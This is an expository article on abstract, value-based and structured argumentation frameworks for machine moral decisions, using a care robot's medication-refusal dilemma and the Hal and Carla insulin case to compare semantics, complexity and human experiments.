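# Abstract, Weighted and Structured Argumentation Frameworks for Encoding Moral Values in Machine Decisions

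## Moral values, arguments and attacks: the basic ideas

Formal argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence and logic that models a decision as a set of conflicting reasons. Each reason is an argument, drawn as a node in a graph. A directed link from one argument to another is an attack, meaning that the first counts against the second. A rule called a semantics determines from the graph which arguments to accept, or how strong each one is. The field took its present form from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Researchers have since applied it to law, medicine and ethics, where people who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to do.

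### What encoding a value involves

A machine that acts on moral values has to identify which actions promote a value and which demote it. It also needs a way to decide what to do when an action promotes one value but demotes another.

In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 papers and found that many use the word "value" without defining it. Authors who do define it mostly describe values as "abstract principles that guide behaviour", such as privacy or autonomy. Some take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic types, including security and benevolence, and held that people rank them by importance.

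Morgan and Wyner also distinguish two ways of encoding a value in a system. In an implicit encoding, the designers choose rules whose effects serve the value, but the program does not represent the value itself. For example, one school-placement system aims at educational equality, but its rules mention only facts such as whether a student has passed a grade threshold or has a disability. In an explicit encoding, an object, function or number in the program represents the value. The difference may not matter much until two values conflict. An implicit system can then only follow its existing rules, because it does not represent the values and so cannot compare them. The argumentation frameworks that handle values encode them explicitly.

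Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, describe a simple way to tell actions apart. They model the world as a set of states, with actions leading from one state to another. A function δ takes the state before, the state after and a value, and returns +, – or =, according to whether the move promotes the value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. They illustrate this with the puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time. Left unattended, the dog eats the chicken and the chicken eats the seeds. The farmer ranks keeping his possessions above making progress, and progress above the company of the dog. If he ferries the dog first, he promotes both progress and companionship but loses the seeds, which he ranks higher. If he ferries the chicken first, he loses nothing. He therefore takes the chicken first, and making the same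 comparison at each later step gets everything across without planning ahead.

The labels depend a good deal on the designer's judgment. If a nurse withholds a drug and the patient's condition stays the same, the designer's choice of baseline determines whether this demotes the patient's well-being or merely fails to promote it. The sign also does not record how much an action promotes a value, so a slight benefit and a life saved are both labelled +.

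Values are easy to confuse with goals and norms. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent wants to bring about or preserve, such as the patient's infection clearing up. A value explains why that state is worth wanting. On Atkinson and Bench-Capon's account, states become goals because they promote values. A norm is a rule of conduct, usually rooted in custom or law, that requires, permits or forbids something, such as "do not medicate a patient without consent". Norms simplify decisions, but as Morgan and Wyner point out, no designer can anticipate every situation, so an agent may sometimes need a reason to break a norm. Values can supply that reason. *Value engineering for autonomous agents*, a position paper, relates the three concepts differently. In it, values enter an agent as goals that give the values their meaning, and norms are the means of promoting those values.

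Better information will not always resolve a conflict between values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain this with an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to fit the one actual world, so complete information should settle a dispute about facts. But when people act, they try to make the world fit what they want. Many futures are possible, and two well-informed people may rationally prefer different ones.

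### Arguments, attacks and the main kinds of framework

An argument in this field is weaker than a proof. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny: I am to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will get me there, so I'll catch the 2.30. Both premises can be true and the conclusion can still be a poor idea, because there may be a safer, earlier train, or something better to do than go to London. Attacks represent objections of this sort.

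They also let a conclusion change when someone adds a fact. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends a drug because the symptoms match a certain condition and the drug treats that condition well. A physician then adds an argument that the patient has a contraindication, which attacks the second reason. The program re-evaluates the whole graph, without anyone having to rewrite the original reasons, and may now recommend avoiding the drug.

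An attack may fail. In frameworks that take preferences or values into account, an attack that still succeeds once these are considered is called a defeat. The main kinds of framework differ in what they add to the basic graph of arguments and attacks.

Dung's abstract frameworks contain only arguments and attacks, represented as nodes and arrows. The semantics does not use their content and returns one or more extensions, which are sets of arguments that can be accepted together.

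Value-based frameworks label each argument with the value it promotes. An audience is a person or group identified by its ranking of values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The same graph of arguments and attacks can therefore yield different verdicts for different audiences.

In structured frameworks, each node is an argument made of premises and inference rules. Attacks follow from that content, for instance when one argument's conclusion is contrary to another's premise. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) uses a structured framework called ASPIC+ to model an ethical theory on which an action is permissible if it accords with principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each agent's values determine which reasons are morally relevant.

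Another approach puts a weight on every attack and lets the evaluation ignore attacks whose combined weight is within a fixed limit, the inconsistency budget. Arguments that attack each other can then be accepted together if the attacks between them fit within that budget.

Graded frameworks give each argument a numerical strength instead of accepting or rejecting it. Each argument starts with a base score, which the semantics adjusts according to the strengths of its attackers and supporters to produce the argument's own strength. A weak attacker typically lowers this strength less than a strong one.

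### The care robot

All of these frameworks can represent the following small dilemma. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) introduces it and encodes it with weights. A care robot brings a patient medication that would very likely help with some health problems, but the patient refuses to take it. The robot can either give the medication or not. Beneficence, the principle of promoting the patient's well-being, favours giving it, while autonomy, the principle of respecting a person's own decisions, favours accepting the refusal.

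The dilemma contains two arguments at the outset and may gain a third:

- G: the robot should give the medication, because it would very likely improve the patient's health. G promotes beneficence.
- R: the robot should not give the medication, because the patient has refused it. R promotes autonomy.
- C: the patient lacks the capacity to refuse.

G and R attack each other, since the robot cannot do both. If C comes to light, it attacks R. It does not deny that the patient said no; it denies that this particular "no" carries the authority that R relies on. C is also a different sort of claim from the other two. It is a matter of fact, which a clinician could investigate, whereas no examination of the patient will reveal whether beneficence outranks autonomy. (On a real ward a finding of incapacity would raise further questions, such as who decides on the patient's behalf. The example leaves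 them out.)

Baldi and colleagues mention other considerations that could affect the case. The medication may have harmful side effects, so non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm, may also matter. Other patients may need the same resources, which raises a question of justice.

### Five questions to ask of a framework

1. Does it give a reason for choosing between conflicting values? As long as G and R simply attack each other, the graph is symmetrical: swap the two labels and it looks exactly as before. A semantics that consults only the graph has to treat them alike. Any reason for preferring one must come from something extra, such as a ranking or a weight.

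2. Can several weak reasons outweigh a strong one? The technical term is accrual, the combining of several reasons for the same conclusion into a stronger case. Suppose the medication causes mild nausea and another patient is waiting for the robot. Neither point would decide the matter alone, but a nurse might well think that together with the refusal they do. If a framework lets a single successful attack knock an argument out, ten attacks achieve no more than one.

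3. Can a person trace the verdict? This is a large part of the appeal of argumentation. Vasileiou and colleagues want users to be able to add, strengthen, weaken or remove arguments and watch the outcome change. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, apply the idea to treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They build one general framework for each treatment option, so that a correction to it can carry over to other patients. Tracing has its limits, though. It shows which arguments produced the verdict, and a consideration that nobody put in the graph leaves no trace.

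4. What does one evaluation cost? Morgan and Wyner found complexity to be the most common limitation in the papers they reviewed. How much it matters depends on where the evaluation sits. One second is nothing to a robot that makes a few decisions an hour, but it would add more than eleven days to a training run of a million steps.

5. Can a program learn its parameters from data? Rankings, weights and base scores have to come from somewhere, and so do the arguments themselves. Vasileiou and colleagues name the need for hand-crafted inputs as the constraint that has often held argumentation back in practice, and they look to language models, which can now extract arguments and attacks from ordinary text. Numbers have an advantage here because a learning algorithm can nudge them a little at a time. The smallest possible change to a strict ranking swaps two values outright.

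### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state, and training aims to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the subject, the Q-value of action a in state s under policy π is

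Q_π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

where E stands for the expected value, r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

For the care robot, the state might record the patient's condition and the refusal. Suppose a designer sets a reward of 10 for a dose taken and a penalty of 4 for overriding a refusal (the figures are invented). If later rewards are ignored, overriding has a Q-value of 6 and holding back has a Q-value of 0, so the robot will learn to override every time. The designer has in effect ranked beneficence above autonomy, but the ranking is only implicit in the two numbers. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that most attempts to make learning agents behave ethically modify either the reward or the policy. The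 reward and the policy are also the obvious places to connect an argumentation component.

### Terms from complexity theory

Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. For an argumentation framework, that size is usually the number of arguments, n. A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm always solves it within about nᵏ steps, for a fixed k. By convention, such problems count as efficiently solvable. Checking every subset of the arguments exceeds this bound, because the number of subsets doubles with each added argument and reaches about a trillion at forty arguments.

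Faster hardware does little to help. Dvořák and Dunne show this in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* with the task of sorting 100 numbers. A computer that performs only 100 operations a second can finish in about two minutes by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, while one that performs a trillion a second but tries every possible ordering will, in the worst case, not finish in any practical amount of time.

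The class NP contains yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a witness, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is whether some set of arguments contains G, has no internal attacks, and attacks every outside argument that attacks it. An algorithm can check a candidate set quickly, but finding one may be hard. In coNP problems, every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. An example is whether every possible ranking of the values leads to the acceptance of G, provided that a single ranking can be checked quickly, because one ranking that rejects G proves that the answer is "no".

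A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently. coNP-complete problems are defined the same way for coNP. An efficient algorithm for any one of these problems would give efficient algorithms for all the rest, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves it in less than exponential time, which most specialists had thought impossible. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow pointed out in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to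 exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. In practice, then, NP-complete problems can still take too long to solve when inputs are large or awkward. The care robot's three arguments have only eight subsets, so a program can try them all.

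## Abstract frameworks: deciding which arguments stand

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduces abstract frameworks with a quarrel between two people, A and B, whose countries are at war. A blames B's government for blocking negotiations, since it does not recognise A's. B replies that A's government does not recognise B's either. A then says that B's government is a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, A wins by having the last word.

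The care-robot dilemma has the same shape once the patient's capacity comes into doubt. Formally, a framework is a pair: a set of arguments and a set of attacks between them. With G (give the medication), R (respect the refusal) and C (the patient lacks the capacity to refuse), these are:

- arguments = {G, R, C}
- attacks = {(G, R), (R, G), (C, R)}

### Which sets of arguments hold together

Dung's definitions apply to sets of arguments, because whether one argument stands depends on which others stand with it.

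- A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks any member, itself included.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension.
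- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

With three arguments there are only eight sets to check:

| Set | Conflict-free? | Admissible? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (no arguments) | yes | yes | no, it defends C |
| {C} | yes | yes | no, it also defends G |
| {G} | yes | yes | no, it leaves out C |
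| {R} | yes | no, R has no answer to C | no |
| {C, G} | yes | yes | yes |
| {G, R}, {C, R}, {C, G, R} | no | no | no |

In the first row, the empty set defends C because C has no attackers. The only complete extension is {C, G}, so it is also the grounded extension and the only preferred one. It is stable too, because it attacks R. Under all of these semantics, the robot should give the medication.

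The semantics do not always agree like this. Every stable extension is preferred and every preferred extension is complete, but neither statement holds in reverse. Every framework has a grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though these may be empty. A framework may have no stable extension.

### Building the grounded extension

A program can find the grounded extension without listing subsets. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Start from the empty set and keep applying F until nothing changes:

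1. F(∅) = {C}, because C has no attackers.
2. F({C}) = {C, G}, because G's only attacker is R, and C attacks R.
3. F({C, G}) = {C, G}, so the process stops.

When a set of arguments grows, it still defends every argument it defended before, so each round can only add arguments. With n arguments, at most n rounds add anything before the process stops. One can get the same result by hand by accepting every unattacked argument, crossing out the arguments these attack, and repeating on what is left. Any arguments that remain at the end are undecided.

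In step 2, C brings G back in by attacking G's attacker, which is called reinstatement. A further argument can undo it. Suppose the hospital discovers that the capacity assessment belongs to a different patient. This new argument, D, attacks C. Now F(∅) = {D}. D protects R from C but not from G, so F({D}) is again {D} and the process stops. The robot is back to the original dilemma, without a verdict.

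### Even cycles: dilemmas

Dung proved that a finite framework without cycles of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. These semantics can therefore give different extensions for a finite framework only if it contains a cycle.

In its first form, the dilemma contains only G and R, which attack each other and so form the shortest even cycle. Because both are attacked, F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {G} and {R}. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat dilemmas as cycles of even length. Grounded semantics accepts neither argument, while preferred semantics allows either but gives no reason to choose between them. A ranking of values can supply that reason. Longer even cycles work the same way. If four arguments each attack the next in a ring, the first and third form one preferred extension and the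 second and fourth form the other.

For Baldi and colleagues, having several extensions is useful because each is a possible resolution of the dilemma, and a human decides between them. This works if a nurse is within call. A robot on its own has more difficulty, because an empty grounded extension is not neutral in practice. If the robot finds no accepted reason to act and does nothing, the patient goes without the medication, which is the outcome R supports. Dung's example of a two-argument cycle concerns whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. One can suspend judgment on that question, but when a decision is needed, doing nothing is usually one of the options in dispute.

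Grounded semantics can also be more cautious than seems reasonable. Suppose two doctors agree that the patient is too confused to refuse treatment, but one blames a stroke and the other a drug reaction, and each rules out the other's diagnosis. The two diagnoses attack each other, and both attack R. Every argument in this graph is attacked, so the grounded extension is empty. But G belongs to both preferred extensions, because either diagnosis defends it against R. An argument is *sceptically* accepted if it belongs to every preferred extension, and *credulously* accepted if it belongs to at least one. Here G is sceptically accepted, while each diagnosis is only credulously accepted. This pattern is called floating reinstatement.

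### Odd cycles

An odd cycle is worse than a dilemma because it has no coherent resolution. Suppose X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. To defend X, one must also accept an argument that attacks Z. Only Y does, but X attacks Y. The same problem arises for Y and Z, so the only admissible set is the empty set, and there is no stable extension. The smallest odd cycle is an argument that attacks itself.

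Dung argued that a model can be correct even if it has no stable extension, which some researchers had taken as a sign of a mistake. He gave the example of three people in a love triangle, each of whom prefers the next to everyone else. No stable pairing exists among the three, but the description of their feelings may be accurate.

Odd cycles can also affect arguments outside them. In the example of G, R and C, if three relatives each testify that the patient understands the refusal, each testimony attacks C. But if each relative also calls another a liar, in a ring, the testimonies form a three-cycle and none of them belongs to an admissible set. R needs one of them to defend it against C, so R doesn't belong to an admissible set either. G can still defend itself against R, and {G} is the only preferred extension. Preferred semantics thus favours overriding the refusal even though all three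 witnesses say that the patient has capacity. The grounded extension is empty.

Baroni, Giacomin and Guida proposed a semantics called CF2 in 2005 to deal with odd cycles. It divides the graph into clusters within which every argument can reach every other by following attacks, then works through the clusters in the direction of the attacks. In each cluster it picks a conflict-free set that cannot be enlarged, without requiring the set to defend itself, and deletes any arguments the set attacks in later clusters. In the example, whichever relative it picks, that testimony removes C and leaves the plain dilemma between G and R. This seems the more sensible answer, though CF2 gets it by accepting a witness whose accuser nobody has answered.

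### Whether people reason this way

Dung presented the theory as an analysis of how humans argue. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 20 people approached in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. Participants rated a conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). In one problem, the first argument was that Mary does not limit her phone use, so she has a large phone bill. The attacking argument was that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit her phone use, and the defending argument was that she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. Across six such problems, average confidence in the conclusion was 5.9 with the first argument alone, 4.0 when the attacking argument was added, and 5.2 when the defending argument was added as well.

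So reinstatement is only partial. Dung's semantics cannot represent this, because they accept the first argument equally with or without the other two. The experimenters suggest that hearing one objection, even a refuted one, prompted people to think of other objections.

A second experiment, with 47 people, compared simple reinstatement with the floating kind, where two rival arguments attack the attacker. Confidence recovered about equally in both, which preferred semantics predicts and grounded semantics does not. The result conflicts with an earlier informal report by the philosopher John Horty that most people he showed an example of a floating conclusion were suspicious of it.

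However, people may not read the attacks in these materials as intended. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, tested this with 27 students and 14 argumentation researchers. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers saw the supposedly one-way attacks as one-way. Most thought the two arguments attacked each other. If they were right, grounded semantics predicts no recovery even in the simple case, and the comparison is much weaker evidence of which semantics people follow.

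Cramer and Guillaume then wrote new arguments, checked them in the same way, and gave them to 130 students, who marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided after a group discussion. For floating reinstatement, they compared the semantics on the two arguments where their predictions differ. When the arguments were drawn from scientific publications, preferred semantics predicted every answer and grounded semantics predicted none. When they were drawn from news reports, preferred semantics predicted 67.5% of answers and grounded semantics 27.5%, perhaps because some students did not believe a story about Donald Trump shooting a lion. For a pattern containing a three-cycle, tested on 25 students with a single set of arguments, CF2 predicted 56% of answers, while grounded and preferred semantics, which make the same predictions for this pattern, predicted 12%.

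Their next experiment gave preferred semantics less support. In Cramer and Guillaume (2019), *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, 61 students had to find buried treasure using tips from islanders who accused one another of lying. The tips formed twelve frameworks with 60 arguments in all. CF2 predicted 75.5% of the answers, grounded semantics 75.0% and preferred semantics 68.4%. Grounded semantics probably scored well because it left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, which mostly matched the answers of anyone who took the shortcut of ticking "undecided" at every sign of doubt. Of the 49 students who answered coherently, 22 fitted this pattern. Among the other 27, CF2 did best, at 80%. The instructions had also told everyone to mark two islanders who accuse each other as undecided, so the experiment cannot show how people judge such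 a conflict without guidance.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, recruited 390 people for three experiments and again found that ratings recovered only partly, to 5.21 from an original 5.61. Showing all the arguments at once produced similar final ratings. The researchers also ask why such findings should matter to a theory of how people *ought* to argue. For a care robot, the answer seems to depend on the purpose, since how nurses actually reason bears on whether they can anticipate the robot's verdicts, but not on whether those verdicts are right. Most of the test arguments were factual (phone bills, enzymes, treasure), with occasional exceptions such as an argument for banning animal testing, so the results may not carry over to conflicts between values.

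### What abstraction buys and what it hides

Because the semantics does not depend on what the nodes contain, the arguments can come from any source, such as a rule base, a doctor's notes or a language model. Dung showed that several existing systems for reasoning with incomplete information are special cases of his framework. So is the stable marriage problem, the task of pairing men with women so that no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other. Each possible couple is an argument, and one couple attacks another if they share a person who prefers the first match. The stable extensions are then exactly the stable pairings. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Dunne (2013) attribute the power of abstract frameworks largely to their use of indivisible arguments and a single kind of attack.

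*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on training agents to follow norms, defends Dung's original framework on practical grounds. Later variants add values, preferences or support between arguments, and each has its advantages. But Alcaraz thinks Dung's version stands out for its simplicity, as propositional logic does among logics, and that this makes it easy to build into working systems. There is a fast algorithm for computing the grounded extension, and some judges of learning agents rely on it.

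The framework leaves out information that matters a good deal for moral decisions. R attacks G because two values conflict, whereas C attacks R because of a fact about the patient, but the graph shows both attacks as the same kind of arrow. It does not record that autonomy or beneficence is involved, or how much is at stake, so the graph is the same for a vitamin tablet as for insulin. Reasons cannot accrue either. If nausea and G also attack each other, the preferred extensions become {G} and {R, nausea}, and the framework still gives no reason to choose between them.

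Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, make a more general complaint. They object to drawing graphs directly from examples in ordinary language, without a theory of what the arguments consist of and why they attack each other. One of their cases concerns friends planning a hike:

- t1: we have time today, so let's go.
- b: it is cloudy, clouds mean rain, so we should cancel.
- t2: the clouds are only early mist and the day will be sunny.
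- d: they are not mist, but they will not grow, so it will stay dry.

Earlier researchers had drawn these as a chain in which d attacks t2, t2 attacks b, and b attacks t1. Dung's semantics then accepts d and b together, although d is for the hike and b is against it. The researchers concluded that attacks alone were not enough and added a support relation, which made the hike firmly accepted. Prakken and de Winter instead attributed the problem to the way the arguments had been drawn, and rebuilt them from premises and rules. This introduced new attacks, because b and d contradict each other about rain, and the hike became acceptable in some preferred extensions but not all.

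The same criticism applies to the care robot example. The attack from C on R runs one way only because R is the claim that the patient refused. If R is instead the claim that the patient *validly* refused, it presupposes capacity and so attacks C in return. The grounded extension is then empty, and the preferred extensions are {C, G} and {R}. Adding this one attack replaces a clear verdict with a dilemma, and the abstract framework provides no way to determine which version is correct. The difficulty Cramer and Guillaume's participants had with one-way attacks suggests that such choices are easy to get wrong. Prakken, in *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, argues similarly that a general account of preferences must specify the structure of arguments and the nature of attacks.

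Prakken and de Winter point out that in real applications the original arguments are always available, so working only with the graph means "deliberately ignoring available information". They still consider abstract frameworks useful when combined with an account of where the arguments and attacks come from. Much of what Alcaraz says is compatible with this. Alcaraz's system adapts the earlier Jiminy design, which builds each stakeholder's arguments from explicit rules before reducing them to an abstract graph for evaluation. The objection is strongest when a designer draws the graph by hand and treats it as the whole model.

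Alcaraz defends grounded semantics but warns that it may lead to undesired behaviour in graphs with mutual attacks, self-attacks or cycles, and advises using something like preferred semantics for these. A moral dilemma is a mutual attack, so the warning applies to the case that a care robot most needs to settle. Preferred semantics doesn't settle it, because it returns both answers.

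## Attaching values to abstract arguments

Dung's framework gives no reason to choose between G and R, because the graph is symmetric between them. Bench-Capon's 2003 paper, *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, supplied a reason by labelling each argument with a value and letting the audience rank the values. The idea comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who stressed that people address their arguments to an audience with its own values. In a debate about tax, for example, both sides may value equality and enterprise, but one wants higher taxes to promote equality and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise, because they rank the two differently.

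### How a ranking decides which attacks succeed

A value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

- AR, a finite set of arguments
- attacks, a set of pairs of arguments, in which no argument attacks itself
- V, a non-empty set of values
- val, a function that gives each argument one value from V
- P, a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values

For an audience a, argument A defeats argument B if

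(A, B) ∈ attacks, and a does not rank val(B) above val(A).

An attack fails only if the audience ranks the target's value strictly higher than the attacker's. It succeeds if the two arguments share a value or if the audience has no preference between their values. The no-preference case causes problems later. To evaluate the framework for one audience, a program deletes the failed attacks and treats what remains as an ordinary Dung framework.

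In the care-robot dilemma, val(G) is beneficence and val(R) is autonomy. For an audience that ranks beneficence first, R's attack on G fails and G's attack on R succeeds, so the only preferred extension is {G}. For an audience that ranks autonomy first, the only preferred extension is {R}. Dung's framework, which does not use values, returned both sets.

An audience can also be an institution, such as a court. In *Pierson v Post*, decided in New York in 1805, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson intercepted it, killed it and carried it off. One argument, which promotes clarity in the law, was that pursuit alone does not make a wild animal yours. Another, which promotes the useful activity of hunting vermin, was that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough. Atkinson and Bench-Capon model the two arguments as attacking each other. The court put clarity first, so Post lost. Atkinson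 and Bench-Capon observe that value preferences change, so courts at other times or in other places may decide such a case differently without any error of logic.

### Facts come first for everyone

Argument C, that the patient lacks the capacity to refuse, does not promote a value in the ordinary sense. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank highest, because ranking another value above fact would be wishful thinking. Audiences may still choose whether to rank autonomy above beneficence.

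C's attack on R therefore succeeds for both audiences, and both accept {C, G}. The audience that ranks beneficence first already accepted G. For the audience that ranks autonomy first, R would defeat G without C, but C defeats R and so reinstates G.

The special rank of facts also means that the result is the same whether or not R attacks C. R attacks C if R is the claim that the patient *validly* refused, and in Dung's framework this attack brought back the dilemma. Here it fails, because an attack from autonomy on a fact always fails. This is reasonable if someone has established C. If the patient's relatives have evidence against C, the modeller should enter that evidence as a separate factual argument.

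Suppose they do, and let K be the new argument that the patient has capacity. C and K attack each other, and no ranking can decide between them because both carry the label "fact".

| Arguments | Beneficence first | Autonomy first |
|---|---|---|
| G, R | {G} | {R} |
| G, R, C | {C, G} | {C, G} |
| G, R, C, K | {C, G} and {K, G} | {C, G} and {K, R} |

In the last row, only the audience that ranks autonomy first needs to find out whether the patient has capacity. The other audience would give the medication either way. A robot could use this to decide whether to call a clinician before acting.

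### Arguments that every audience accepts

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it belongs to every preferred extension for every audience. It is *subjectively acceptable* if it belongs to at least one preferred extension for at least one audience, and *indefensible* if it belongs to none. In the plain dilemma, G and R are both subjectively acceptable. Once C is established, G is objectively acceptable and R is indefensible, so people who disagree about the importance of autonomy can still agree on what the robot should do.

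Neither objective acceptance nor sceptical acceptance in Dung's framework implies the other. Bench-Capon illustrates the difference with three arguments. X promotes the value red, while Y and Z promote blue; X attacks Y, and Y attacks Z. Without values, the only preferred extension is {X, Z}. An audience that ranks red first gets the same extension. For an audience that ranks blue first, X's attack fails, Y defeats Z, and the extension is {X, Y}. So Z is sceptically accepted but not objectively acceptable.

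If Z also attacks X, the three arguments form a cycle, and Dung's preferred semantics accepts none of them. With values, the extensions are still {X, Z} when red ranks first, because Z's attack on X fails, and {X, Y} when blue ranks first, because Y is undefeated and defeats Z. X is in both extensions, so it is objectively acceptable. Bench-Capon proves more generally that every odd cycle with exactly two values contains at least one objectively acceptable argument. Adding values can therefore make arguments acceptable in some odd cycles where the plain framework accepts none.

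This works best with few values. If every argument had its own value and all rankings were allowed, no attacked argument could be objectively acceptable, since some audience would rank its attacker's value first. G is objectively acceptable despite being attacked because the rule about facts excludes some rankings. Using few values also leaves fewer rankings to check, since four values have 24 possible rankings and ten have more than three million.

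### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon's main example is a moral problem that the legal philosopher Jules Coleman discussed and George Christie later took up. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses into a coma, he runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The problem is whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation.

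| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: Hal may use another's property to save his life | life | none |
| Ownership: it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights | property | Necessity |
| Compensation: if Hal compensates Carla, her rights are intact | property | Ownership, Danger |
| Poverty: nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | life | Compensation |
| Danger: Hal is endangering Carla's life | life | Necessity |
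| Supply: Carla has plenty of insulin | fact | Danger |

The debate adds these arguments one at a time, and Coleman's version has only the first three. Compensation defeats Ownership because they share a value. Both audiences therefore accept Necessity and Compensation, which means Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it.

Christie argued that Hal should be allowed the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, and that if a poor Hal need not pay, a richer one need not either. This argument, Poverty, attacks Compensation. An audience that ranks life first now rejects Compensation, while one that ranks property first keeps it. Both still accept Necessity. In a plain Dung framework, Poverty would defeat Compensation, which would free Ownership to defeat Necessity, the conclusion Christie wanted to keep.

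Bench-Capon points out that a supporter of compensation would gain nothing by replying that poverty does not excuse theft, because this reply also promotes property. It fails for an audience that ranks life first and is unnecessary for one that ranks property first.

If life ranks first, Danger defeats Necessity and Hal is not justified. If property ranks first, Compensation defeats Danger, on the grounds that Carla is not at risk if she is properly compensated, and Hal is justified. Strangely, then, the argument for saving Hal's life survives only for an audience that ranks life below property. This follows from the definitions, but it seems to reflect the weakness of Compensation as an answer to Danger more than a truth about ethics.

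If Supply is accepted as a fact, it defeats Danger for everyone, and Necessity becomes objectively acceptable again. But if someone disputes how much insulin Carla had, a critic who ranks life first can still reject Necessity by choosing to believe that she was short of it. Bench-Capon therefore advises settling the facts before trying to persuade anyone about values.

### Why each audience gets one answer

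The main theorem about these frameworks explains why the examples without factual disputes gave each audience a single extension.

*Theorem.* Suppose an audience ranks every pair of values, and no cycle of attacks lies within a single value. Then the framework has exactly one preferred extension for that audience, and it is not empty.

*Proof.*

1. Take any cycle of attacks. Its arguments carry at least two different values. Let v be the one that the audience ranks lowest.
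2. Follow the cycle round, starting from an argument with value v. At some point, an argument with value v attacks one with a different value, w.
3. The audience ranks w above v, so this attack fails and the cycle is broken.
4. The same reasoning applies to every cycle, so the graph of defeats has no cycles. By Dung's result on finite frameworks without cycles, it therefore has exactly one preferred extension.
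5. In a finite graph without cycles, at least one argument has no defeaters. Otherwise one could trace defeaters backwards for ever, and would eventually meet the same argument twice, which would be a cycle. The extension contains every undefeated argument, so it is not empty. ∎

Step 3 works only if the audience ranks every pair of values. Bench-Capon's definition of a ranking requires only that preferences be transitive and asymmetric, so an audience can leave two values unranked. His theorem is false for such audiences. If a nurse has no view on whether beneficence outranks autonomy, both attacks between G and R succeed, and the preferred extensions are {G} and {R}. The dilemma returns even though the cycle contains two values. In a three-cycle with three unranked values, the only preferred extension is empty.

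*Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) requires the order over values to be total if arguments need to be compared. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) also requires a preference relation, such as a strict total order, before applying the semantics. A slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that every cycle contains at least one attack on a higher-ranked value. A designer who cannot get a hospital to rank all its values can check the cycles and ask only about the pairs of values that matter there.

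The other condition, that no cycle lies within one value, excludes some real dilemmas. If two patients need the robot at the same moment, the argument for helping one and the argument for helping the other attack each other, and both promote beneficence. Ranking the values cannot settle which patient to help, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Bench-Capon's claim that a single-valued cycle is a sure sign of flawed reasoning, apart from disputes about facts, therefore seems too strong.

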